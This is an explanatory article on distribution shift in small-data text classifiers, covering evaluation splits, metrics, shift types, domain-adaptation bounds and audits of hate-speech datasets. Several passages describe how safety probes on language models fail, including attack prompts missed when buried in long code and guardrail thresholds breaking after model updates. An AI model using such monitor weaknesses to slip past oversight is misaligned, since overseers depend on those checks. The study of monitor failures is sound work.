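# Distribution shift and the reliability of deployed language classifiers trained on small datasets

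## What distribution shift is, and what a held-out test measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers in use are built by supervised learning, in which people label example texts and an algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the labels. The developers then test the model on labelled texts that they kept out of training. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and test the model and the data it receives in use. Shift that develops over time is called drift. Shift doesn't produce an error message. The classifier still labels every text, and its error rate can rise unnoticed until someone compares its labels with the correct ones.

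Many of these classifiers are trained on small datasets, meaning a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of labelled texts. Training usually starts from a language model pretrained on general text.

### From 5,000 messages to a released classifier

As an invented example, an energy supplier receives customer messages through a form on its website. It wants urgent messages, such as reports of a gas smell or a house without power, at the top of the queue. It exports 5,000 messages received from April to June, and two staff members label each one as urgent or not urgent using a one-page guideline. They label 500 messages, or one in ten, as urgent.

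A script then shuffles the messages and divides them into three parts, called splits: 4,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for the final test. It keeps the share of urgent messages in each split at one in ten.

Four thousand messages are far too few to teach a model English, so the developers start from a pretrained model, which others have already trained on a very large body of unlabelled text. An encoder such as Google's widely used BERT converts a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar wording or meaning tend to have similar embeddings. The developers add a classification head, a small layer that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of both the head and the pretrained model in small steps to reduce the error on the training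 messages. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned three encoders of the BERT family in this way for up to four passes through the data, and validation performance typically peaked within the first pass.

A method that requires less computation is to leave the large model unchanged and train only a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of its Gemini language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

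The supplier's developers save a copy of the model after each training pass, try several settings, and keep the version that does best on the 500 validation messages. They also use these messages to pick the threshold, the score above which a message goes to the top of the queue. The chosen version's validation score is a little too high, because it beat the other nineteen versions partly by luck, so the developers don't use the test split until they have made these choices. The chosen version labels 94% of the test messages correctly, and the supplier releases it in September.

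### What the 94% estimates

That held-out accuracy estimates how often this one fitted model would be right on further web-form messages from April to June, labelled by the same two people under the same guideline. With 500 test messages, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 96%. Only 50 of those messages are urgent. If the classifier catches 40 of them, or 80%, the interval is wider, from roughly 69% to 91%.

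As *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (2022) explains, a score from a single split estimates the test error for one particular training set, not the method's expected error across all the training sets that developers might have drawn. A different 4,000 messages would have produced a somewhat different classifier and a different score, and researchers in language processing seldom repeat the draw to measure the difference.

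To expect the same 94% in September, the supplier must assume that every pair of a message *x* and its correct label *y*, in the collection and in use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution p(x, y), which governs how often each pair turns up. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for independent and identically distributed. The error rate is an average over p(x, y), so if the distribution is the same in both places, the expected error is the same too. Shuffling makes the training and test splits alike, but it doesn't make either of them like the autumn's messages. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice for generated text, relays the criticism that using i.i.d. splits takes that likeness for granted. A shortcut that the collection process created, called a shared artefact, also appears in all three splits. Independence can fail as well. For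 example, if a customer writes three times about one fault, those messages may land in both training and test.

The estimate can be too high even without an obvious change in the world. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with deliberately awkward ones, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Random splits gave over-optimistic estimates, and even the worst-case splits often underestimated the error on new samples of text from the same domain. Developers can choose how to split their data, and the supplier could have trained on April and May and tested on June. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, holds that the split determines which form of generalisation an evaluation measures, and that no single choice is right for every purpose.

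### Counting errors

Accuracy conceals a good deal when one class is rare. Suppose the test messages came out like this:

| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not urgent | 20 | 430 | 450 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The 94% accuracy is (40 + 430) / 500. A program that flagged nothing would score 90%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are urgent, is 40/60, or 0.67. Recall, the share of urgent messages that the classifier flags, is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. The false-positive rate is 20/450, about 4.4%.

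All these numbers depend on the threshold. If the supplier lowers it, recall rises and precision usually falls. Two other measures, AUC and average precision, need no threshold because they depend only on how the scores rank the messages. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), is the chance that a random urgent message scores above a random non-urgent one. The test split contains 50 × 450 = 22,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.96 means that 21,600 are in the right order. Random guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each urgent message in the ranked list. With three urgent messages at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the values are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the mean is 0.87. Random guessing gives an average precision of roughly the share of urgent messages, here 0.1, so a high value is harder to reach when the class is rare.

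For that reason, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tuned their classifier on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. The classifier detects self-harm in the notes that nurses write when a patient arrives at an emergency department, and only 1.4% of the notes at the main hospital recorded it. The team then chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development data and kept it fixed.

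A frozen threshold can fail even when the classifier ranks texts as well as before. If every score rises by the same amount, AUC does not change, but texts that used to score just below the threshold now cross it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes that flag harmful prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then updated the underlying language model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18, so tracking AUC alone would not have revealed the problem.

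### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the mix of texts, p(y) the proportions of the classes, p(y|x) the probability of each label for a given text, and p(x|y) the mix of texts within a class. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, classifies shifts in the standard way, by which factor changes.

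In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The supplier launches a phone app in September, and six-word messages with no greeting start to arrive alongside the long ones from the web form. A message such as "No power since 6" is as urgent as it would have been in May. But the training split contained few messages this short, so the classifier's scores for them are based on little evidence.

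In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, the supplier opens an emergency phone line, and the urgent share of written messages drops from 10% to 2% because most customers in trouble now call. The urgent messages that still arrive read as before. Recall and the false-positive rate hold steady because each is computed within a single class. Among 500 messages there are now 10 urgent ones, of which the classifier flags 8, and 490 others, of which it flags about 22. Precision therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.27, even though accuracy rises to just over 95%.

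In concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same. From November the supplier counts a loss of heating as urgent, but the classifier still labels "My boiler has stopped working" as not urgent, which was correct in May. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) connects this kind of shift with classes that people define relative to some frame of reference. "Urgent" is such a class. Pure concept shift cannot be detected by inspecting the incoming texts alone.

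The same paper calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle, and an example shows why. If a type of ambiguous message is nine times as common among urgent messages as among the rest, and 10% of all messages are urgent, the odds that a message of that type is urgent are (1/9) × 9, or even. If only 2% are urgent, the odds fall to (1/49) × 9, a probability of about 16%. So label shift changes p(y|x) for every ambiguous text, even though the definition of "urgent" stays the same. The same change can count as both covariate and label shift only where the text completely determines the label. Real events rarely fit just one category. A cold snap in November would bring more urgent messages, on different subjects, labelled under a new rule.

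### Where change comes from in language

Topics change when the supplier starts to sell heat pumps and customers write about faults that nobody had in spring. Vocabulary changes too, sometimes within one profession. Rozova and colleagues corrected the spelling of triage notes with a fixed dictionary of 43,909 misspellings built from the notes in their development set. The dictionary can correct a misspelling found in those notes, such as "aggitated", but not one that first appears in later notes.

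Style changes with the writer, even when the subject stays the same. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists authors, audiences and data sources among the things that distinguish genres of text. In one of its examples, classifiers do not transfer well between short film reviews by experts and long ones by laypeople. Researchers call a test in-distribution when its data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different source.

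Templates are easy to overlook. If the supplier's web team adds the line "In an emergency, please ring us" to the form, and the export attaches it to every message, they will all contain the word "emergency". Machine-written training texts also repeat certain wording. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write training conversations, and the first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes. The researchers tested the finished probes on outside datasets, including real dialogues, that differ considerably from the training conversations.

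A change in input length alone can make a classifier fail. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on short prompts. The probe averages its score over every token in the input. It missed 14% of short attack prompts, but 99% of attack requests buried in very long stretches of program code, presumably because the few harmful words hardly changed the average.

The remaining source is a change in an upstream model, whose output the classifier takes as input. The numbers computed from users' texts can then change even if the texts do not. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and rescored the same test texts after routine updates to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of comparisons. Light fine-tuning did so in 43%, and in 54% when the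 model was also quantized. The energy supplier would face the same risk if it bought its embeddings from a vendor that updates its model.

### Systems of this kind in 2026, and why their labelled sets stay small

Content moderation is a clear example of concept shift, because a policy change can change the correct label for the same text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of traditional safety classifiers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, and the classifier has to infer the policy from the labels without receiving it as input. When the policy changes, they must retrain the classifier. OpenAI's newer model takes the written policy as input, so it doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. However, OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform this model, and that the company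 runs small, fast classifiers first to decide which content to send for slower review.

Probes on large models are often trained on even less data. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 training examples, of which only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini. According to Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, a linear probe needs tens to hundreds of labelled examples. But Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained their probes on more than a million chunks of text labelled by a language model.

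Medical datasets vary widely in size. *Automated ICD-10–Anchored Classification of Primary Care Text Data* describes about 53,000 labelled general-practice records in 47 categories. The self-harm system, which an Australian youth mental health organisation has deployed, had 319,288 notes for development, which is outside the small range.

An organisation could instead prompt a large general model and skip the training, but the usual objections are cost and control. Valdes Gonzalez found that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The benchmarks had 25,000 to 560,000 training texts, so the accuracy result may not hold for a set of 5,000. An organisation can also run fine-tuned encoders on its own machines, which keeps private text in-house. *Exploiting survey and online patient experience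 comments in general practice* favoured a local fine-tuned model, despite the labelling work, because it provides a measuring instrument that stays the same from year to year.

That work keeps the sets small. Rozova and colleagues estimated that it takes up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 short notes, including audits. If 1.4% of notes are positive, a team would have to read about 36,000 to find 500 cases of self-harm, which would take around 700 hours. Longer documents take even more time. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, fifteen clinicians signed up to label intensive-care notes and ten dropped out. Labelling 300 notes took about 15 months. The researchers had planned these notes as a pilot but kept them as the final set. For probes, the obstacle is often that few examples exist. Checkervarty notes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts one most wants to monitor.

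A good held-out score can also persuade a team to stop labelling. *Enhancing diabetes risk stratification through natural language processing* describes fine-tuning BERT on 200 medical records and treats an F1 of 0.86 on 50 validation records as confirmation that the approach was adequate. Those 50 records came from the same batch of 300 as the training records, and the team had also used them to set the threshold.

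## Theory: why a good held-out score says little about shifted data

Three things can make a classifier appear better than it is. Words can correlate with the labels by chance in the training texts. Developers can consult the test split so often that the best score on it is partly luck. And the collection can contain a pattern that later texts lack. Testing on newly labelled texts from the same collection would expose the chance correlations and the lucky score, but not the pattern, because the new texts contain it too.

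### Words that match a class by chance

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of texts in two classes, and a word that has nothing to do with the classes occurs in exactly six texts. Each of the six is equally likely to belong to either class, so the probability that all six belong to the same class is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32. That is unlikely for any one word, but a collection contains thousands of rare words. Of 10,000 such words, about 312 would occur in only one class. A training algorithm can't distinguish them from words that do indicate the class using these counts alone.

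A perfect match by chance is most likely in a small training set. In a set about three times as large, the same word would occur in about 20 texts, and the probability would drop to about 1 in 524,000.

A held-out test catches this error. In the test split, the 312 words are equally likely to appear in either class, so a classifier that relies on them gets only about half of the affected texts right. The training score is high and the test score is lower. But if all six mentions of a street name come from one customer, and that customer's seventh message is in the test split, the accidental match holds there too. Keeping all of a customer's messages in the same split prevents this.

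Developers can also check whether a correlation is too strong to be due to chance. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) counted how often each of 28,000 words occurred with each label in a large collection of sentence pairs. They applied a significance test with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter the more words it covers. Adapted to two balanced classes, their test flags a word that occurs *n* times if the share of its occurrences in one class exceeds roughly 0.5 + 4.96/(2√*n*). It can never flag a word with six occurrences, because the required share is above 100%. The threshold is about 75% for a word with 100 occurrences and 52.5% for one with 10,000.

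Passing the test means the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from either the task itself or the way people gathered the texts. Gardner and colleagues treat the two alike because they want to know whether a machine understands language, and they argue that no single word should reveal the label in such a test. But they accept that a system built only to sort film reviews can benefit from using the word "amazing". A deployed classifier can use a correlation from either source, provided it will last.

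### Repeated use of a small test split

If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% and the test split has 150 texts, the standard error of the score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 150), or 2.4 percentage points. Suppose the developers compare 50 versions on this split, all with a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the top version scores about 95.5%, which is 5.5 points above its true accuracy.

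The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, in percentage points and at a true accuracy of 90%.

| Test texts | Standard error | 95% interval for one version | Inflation, best of 10 | Inflation, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.4 | ± 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 1.3 | ± 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | ± 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because versions of one model are trained on mostly the same texts and tend to make the same mistakes. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves the inflation. Where the versions differ in quality, part of the top-scoring version's lead is real.

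A team can make the same kind of selection slowly by retraining every month, checking each version on the same 150 texts and releasing only the ones that improve the score. The remedy is to label a new set of texts from the same collection, which takes time, and score the chosen version on those. In the example with 50 versions, the winner would score 90% on average on the new set.

### Patterns that every split shares

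A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collection but not in the task. Suppose the energy supplier builds a second classifier, to separate complaints from enquiries. It takes the complaints from an archive of typed-up letters and an equal number of enquiries from the web form. Letters are long and form messages are short, so the rule "more than 100 words means complaint" agrees with the label for 95% of the texts.

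A classifier that has learned this rule scores about 95% on the training, validation and test splits. In cross-validation, the developers divide the collection into, say, five parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other four. They again get about 95% each time, but this agreement is evidence only that the five parts resemble each other. After release, complaints and enquiries both arrive through the web form. If length now agrees with the correct label only 60% of the time, the classifier's accuracy is 60%.

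A larger test split doesn't make the score a better guide to accuracy on shifted data. With 10,000 test texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to 95.4%, but it applies only to the test split's mixture of letters and form messages, which the classifier will never receive again.

A larger validation split can make developers more likely to choose a classifier that will fail in use. Suppose another version of the classifier classifies texts by their content and is right 90% of the time, both in the collection and in use. The developers keep whichever version scores higher on the validation texts. If the two versions err independently, they choose the length rule about nine times in ten with 100 validation texts, and more than 99 times in 100 with 500.

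Gardner and colleagues show with a simple model why more training data from the same source doesn't remove such a pattern either. In their model, a collector draws texts from an unbiased source in which a given word occurs equally often with positive and negative labels. Whenever the word appears with a negative label, the collector discards the text with probability *r* and draws another. For each positive text with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones survive on average, so the positive share among texts with the word is

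1 / (2 − *r*).

The share is two thirds if the collector discards half of these negative texts, and 91% if the collector discards nine tenths. The formula does not include the size of the collection, so collecting more texts only brings the observed share closer to the biased value. It also makes weaker biases statistically detectable, which increases the number of flagged words. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the result of many human biases, such as instructions that prompt annotators to use certain phrases, and not as a literal description of how people collect data.

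In their survey, Li and colleagues call features like text length in the supplier's collection "biased features". These features are irrelevant to the task under the true distribution, but a model trained on the collection learns them as if they were relevant.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Theorists have worked out what a held-out score can guarantee once the texts change. The classic result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A domain, in their sense, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that assigns the correct labels. The classifier learns from a source domain, S, and then has to work in a target domain, T. Let H be the set of all classifiers that the training method could produce, for example all linear classifiers over a fixed list of words. Then for every classifier *h* in H,

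ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ.

The left-hand side, ε_T(*h*), is the error rate in use, which the supplier wants to know. On the right are three terms:

- **Source error, ε_S(*h*).** This is the error rate in the source domain, and a clean held-out test estimates it. For the supplier's first classifier it is 0.06.
- **Divergence, *d*(S, T).** Take any two classifiers in H and find how often they disagree on source texts and how often on target texts. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair in H can produce. It lies between 0 and 1, and measuring it takes no labels.
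- **Best joint error, λ.** Each classifier in H has an error rate in the source and one in the target. λ is the smallest sum of the two that any single classifier achieves. Call that classifier *h*\*.

The proof starts in the target domain, where *h* can be wrong only if *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most ε_T(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement. That rate differs between target and source by at most ½ *d*(S, T). In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h*\*). Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(*h*\*) + ε_T(*h*\*) is λ.

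Many later bounds have the same form. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), such bounds inevitably include the source error, a divergence and a term that nobody can estimate.

### Why the bound is usually too loose

To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the estimated divergence. Suppose the supplier trains one to separate web-form messages from app messages, and it misclassifies 10% of each. The divergence is then at least about 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. The bound on the error in use adds half of that, so it is at least 0.06 + 1.6/2 = 0.86, even before adding λ. At best, the supplier could be sure that its original classifier gets at least 14% of app messages right, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

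If the second classifier separates the two sources perfectly, the bound on the error rate is at least 1, so it holds for every classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, identify this as a basic weakness of such bounds, because an obvious difference between two domains may be harmless. If the app added "Sent from my phone" to every message, anyone could tell the two sources apart, yet the urgency classifier might make no extra mistakes. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, even if the shift doesn't affect the supplier's own classifier.

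Small samples make matters worse. With *m* unlabelled texts from each domain, the bound needs a further term for sampling error,

4 √[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*],

where *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with Amazon reviews of five types of product. They had 1,600 labelled and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type, and used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601. For *m* = 5,000 and δ = 0.05 the extra term comes to 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 98 million texts from each domain.

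They acknowledged that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and instead checked whether error followed the pattern that the theory predicts. It did, with classifiers for clothing reviews making more errors when their training reviews came from a more distant type of product. So an estimated divergence can help rank possible sources of training data even where it can't supply a usable error rate. But Michel (2021) points out in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* that it is unclear how to measure the similarity in meaning of two sentences, let alone the distance between two distributions of them.

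Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds. Twenty-two contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks that classified digits and chest X-rays. All four exceeded 1, which is too loose to be informative. Part of the looseness came from a penalty for how far training moves the network's weights from a starting point. When they used some of the training data to choose a better starting point, some of the bounds became informative.

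However, Breitholtz and Johansson worked under favourable conditions. They built both tasks so that the correct labels stayed the same and every kind of target image also occurred in the source, and they treated the exact ratio between the two distributions as known. The supplier doesn't know whether the first two conditions will hold for next autumn's messages, and doesn't know the ratio either.

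### The term that needs target labels

Concept shift enters the bound through the best joint error λ. Suppose the messages don't change, but a new policy reverses the correct label for 8% of them. The divergence is zero, but λ is at least 0.08, because any classifier gives each of these messages a single label, which is wrong under either the old policy or the new one.

Estimating λ requires labelled target texts, because a team has to know how well the best classifier would do in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a team with enough of these texts would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their setting, the formula puts no weight on the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target texts, however many source texts are available. For the Amazon reviews they took λ to be negligible, since words that praise a book mostly also praise a saucepan. That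 assumption is plausible for product reviews but much less so for a category such as "urgent", which the supplier can redefine at any time.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proves that a different training objective can remove the source error from the bound, but λ remains. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case and that nobody can estimate it in general without labels from the target.

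Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, measure concept shift by comparing the labels of similar inputs in the source and target domains. Older measures have no definite value when an input occurs in only one domain, because data from the other domain can't show what label it would have had there. Chen and Xia's bound can be computed from samples, but these must include labelled target texts. A team that has such texts can measure its classifier's error directly, and would use the method mainly to find out how much of the error comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels.

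Without target labels, a bound has to replace λ with an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg train a "critic", a second classifier that agrees with the deployed one on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. They assume that the deployed classifier's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. On their image benchmarks, the bound held almost every time. But with 500 labelled source texts and 5,000 unlabelled target texts, it would have to add 11 points for sampling error alone. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) also proves that training with the usual objectives can fail to find the critic that disagrees most, which would make the bound too low.

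### When only the class proportions change

Pure label shift is a case where theory gives an exact answer, because recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. If π is the share of positive texts, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

A hypothetical classifier has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 on a test set that its developers balanced to be half positive. The table shows its results on 10,000 texts as positives become rarer.

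| Share of positives | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 0.99 | 97.0% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 0.83 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 0.49 | 99.0% |

A team that knows the new share of positives can do this calculation before release, but the answer depends heavily on *f*, which the team may know only roughly from a small test split. If the split has 200 negative texts and the classifier wrongly flags two, the estimate of *f* is 0.01, with a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.036. In the balanced collection, precision is at least 0.96 across that interval, so the uncertainty hardly matters. When 5% of texts are positive, precision could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.98.

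### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these results shows how large the shifts in real text are. They take the divergence and λ as inputs, and mathematics alone puts hardly any limit on either. Michel gives the extreme case of a two-class task in which every label flips, which fits the general definition of distribution shift and would turn an accuracy of 95% into 5%. Only measurements on real texts can show where a typical year's drift falls between no change and this extreme.

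Theory also does not determine which rule a model will learn. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) uses this to explain why accuracy can fall even when the correct label for every input stays the same. Some features of an input have a relation to the label that holds everywhere, while others have one that is incidental to a single domain, and a model trained on limited and biased data may use either kind. In the complaints example, the length and content of a message both predict the label well, and the bound applies equally to a classifier that uses one or the other. Models with the same held-out score can rely on different features even when they were trained identically except for the random seed, a problem that researchers call underspecification.

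Gardner and colleagues looked for signs of such a choice in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on their sentence pairs. They gave the model single words as input. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 points more than weakly linked words did. In a similar model fine-tuned on a different collection, the difference was only 2 points. The experiment shows that the models had absorbed these correlations, but it doesn't show how many of their answers on real texts depended on the correlations, because single words are very unlike the sentence pairs in their training data.

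## Audits of datasets in which every split shares the same flaw

To find the reason for a high held-out score, an auditor takes a dataset that other researchers have used, removes a suspected pattern or splits the texts differently, and measures how far the score falls. Two audits are detailed enough to follow step by step. One examines a Twitter hate speech dataset in which two people wrote most of the hateful messages. The other examines a fake news dataset in which all the genuine articles came from one news agency.

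### Hateful tweets from two accounts

In 2016 Waseem and Hovy published about 16,000 tweets labelled "racist", "sexist" or neither, and the collection became one of the most popular datasets for hate-speech detection. By 2018 the best methods had an F1 of 0.93 or more on it. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) set out to test how well two of these methods would do on other tweets. They could still download 14,949 of the original tweets and identify the account that posted each one.

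Eight users wrote all the racist tweets, and one of them wrote 96%. The sexist tweets came from 491 users, but one of them wrote 44%. Together, these two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets.

Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that called every tweet by two prolific users harmful, and every other tweet harmless, would reach an F1 of 0.87. A classifier can learn to recognise these users without seeing any names, because a prolific user tends to repeat the same subjects and phrases. Random splitting puts both users' tweets in both the training and test data, so recognising them raises the classifier's held-out score.

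### Two errors in the published methods

Before they reached the problem of the authors, Arango and colleagues found that each method had also let test data into training.

Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on the labelled tweets to produce an embedding of each word, then averaged the embeddings over each tweet and trained a second model on the averages. They cross-validated only the second step. The network had already been trained on the labels of every tweet, including those used for testing, so its embeddings carried information about the test labels. When Arango and colleagues trained the network on the training tweets alone, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.73.

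Agrawal and Awekar (2018) had too few hateful tweets, so they oversampled them, including each one three times. They did this before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Oversampling is harmless if developers do it after splitting and only to the training set. Correcting the order lowered F1 from 0.945 to 0.80.

Arango and colleagues calculated that, with 15% of the data in the test set, a hateful tweet that appears three times in the data has a 38% chance of being in both the training and test sets. They then used 38% as the recall of a program that flags any test tweet it has seen in training, and put its average F1 at 0.66. This understates the leak, because a hateful tweet in the test set has no copy in training only if its other two copies are also in the test set, and the probability of that is 0.15², or about 2%. The program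 would therefore catch about 98% of the hateful tweets in the test set, and its F1 would be about 0.99.

### Testing on users the model has never seen

The corrected scores were still inflated because tweets from the two prolific users appeared in both the training and test data. Arango and colleagues fixed this by putting all of each user's tweets in either the training set or the test set. They also tested the two methods on 9,000 tweets about women and immigrants from SemEval 2019, a research competition. The table gives the macro-averaged F1, the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores. The last two rows merge racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class.

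| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Errors corrected | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| SemEval 2019 tweets | 0.475 | 0.472 |
| Same dataset, unseen users | 0.439 | 0.349 |

The class mix varied between these tests, which affects F1 but not recall, and recall fell just as sharply. On unseen users, the two methods detected only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

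The exact values in the last row are less certain than the direction. They are averages over three splits of the users, and in one split a single person wrote nearly all the hateful test tweets. The scores therefore measure how the methods did on a few particular writers.

Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added hateful tweets from another collection, which brought the total to 7,006 tweets, fewer than half as many as before. The F1 for the hateful class on the SemEval tweets rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one method and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other. They took this as further evidence that the distribution of tweets across users matters.

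The gain is smaller than it looks, because about 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful and a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.59 for that class. The retrained classifiers had moved closer to flagging everything, and wrongly flagged 58% and 67% of the harmless tweets. Their macro-averaged F1 rose by only 4 and 7 points. The repair may also have introduced a new shared artefact. Every tweet from the second collection was hateful, so a classifier could learn to recognise that collection instead of hateful language.

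### Later tests on hate speech

Other researchers have since found the same kind of fall with newer models. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review by Yin and Zubiaga (2021), reports that fine-tuned BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-averaged F1 when moved between four datasets of abusive tweets. Authorship is only one of the causes it describes. In the Waseem and Hovy data, "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with hate, probably because of the topics the tweets happened to cover. Labelling rules also differ. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines count a tweet as hateful if it uses a sexist or racial slur, while annotators of another popular dataset were told that no particular word is enough. A classifier moved between the two therefore faces both new texts and a new definition of hate, and the fall in its score doesn't separate their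 effects.

A classifier can do much worse on a new dataset even when it covers the same subject as the training data. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) compared 13 datasets. One model scored 0.87 on the sexism dataset it was trained on and 0.52 on another that also covers sexism. For the same type of model, training on a mixture of datasets gave an average F1 of 0.69, against 0.58 for the best single dataset of the same size. However, the mixture included tweets from every dataset in the test, so much of that advantage comes from testing in-distribution. The mixture also scored higher on a small set of tweets collected separately, 0.69 to 0.59, but only 20 of those tweets were hateful.

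A change in class balance can account for part of the drop in a classifier's score between datasets. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on one set of English tweets and tested it on another. Macro-averaged F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431, which they attribute to different annotation standards. But about two thirds of the training tweets were inoffensive, compared with 12% of the new test tweets. Labelling every tweet in such a test set offensive would score 0.47, higher than the trained model. The experiment can't separate the effect of annotation standards from that of class balance.

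The mix changes in the opposite direction when a classifier is used on ordinary traffic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day. Only 0.7% were hateful on average. Publicly available detectors had an average precision of 0.09 on these tweets, against 0.40 on academic datasets. Some of that gap arises because hateful tweets are rare, since random guessing would score about 0.007. But the detectors also mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. About a third of the 50 tweets scored highest by the best detector for each language or country were offensive but not hateful.

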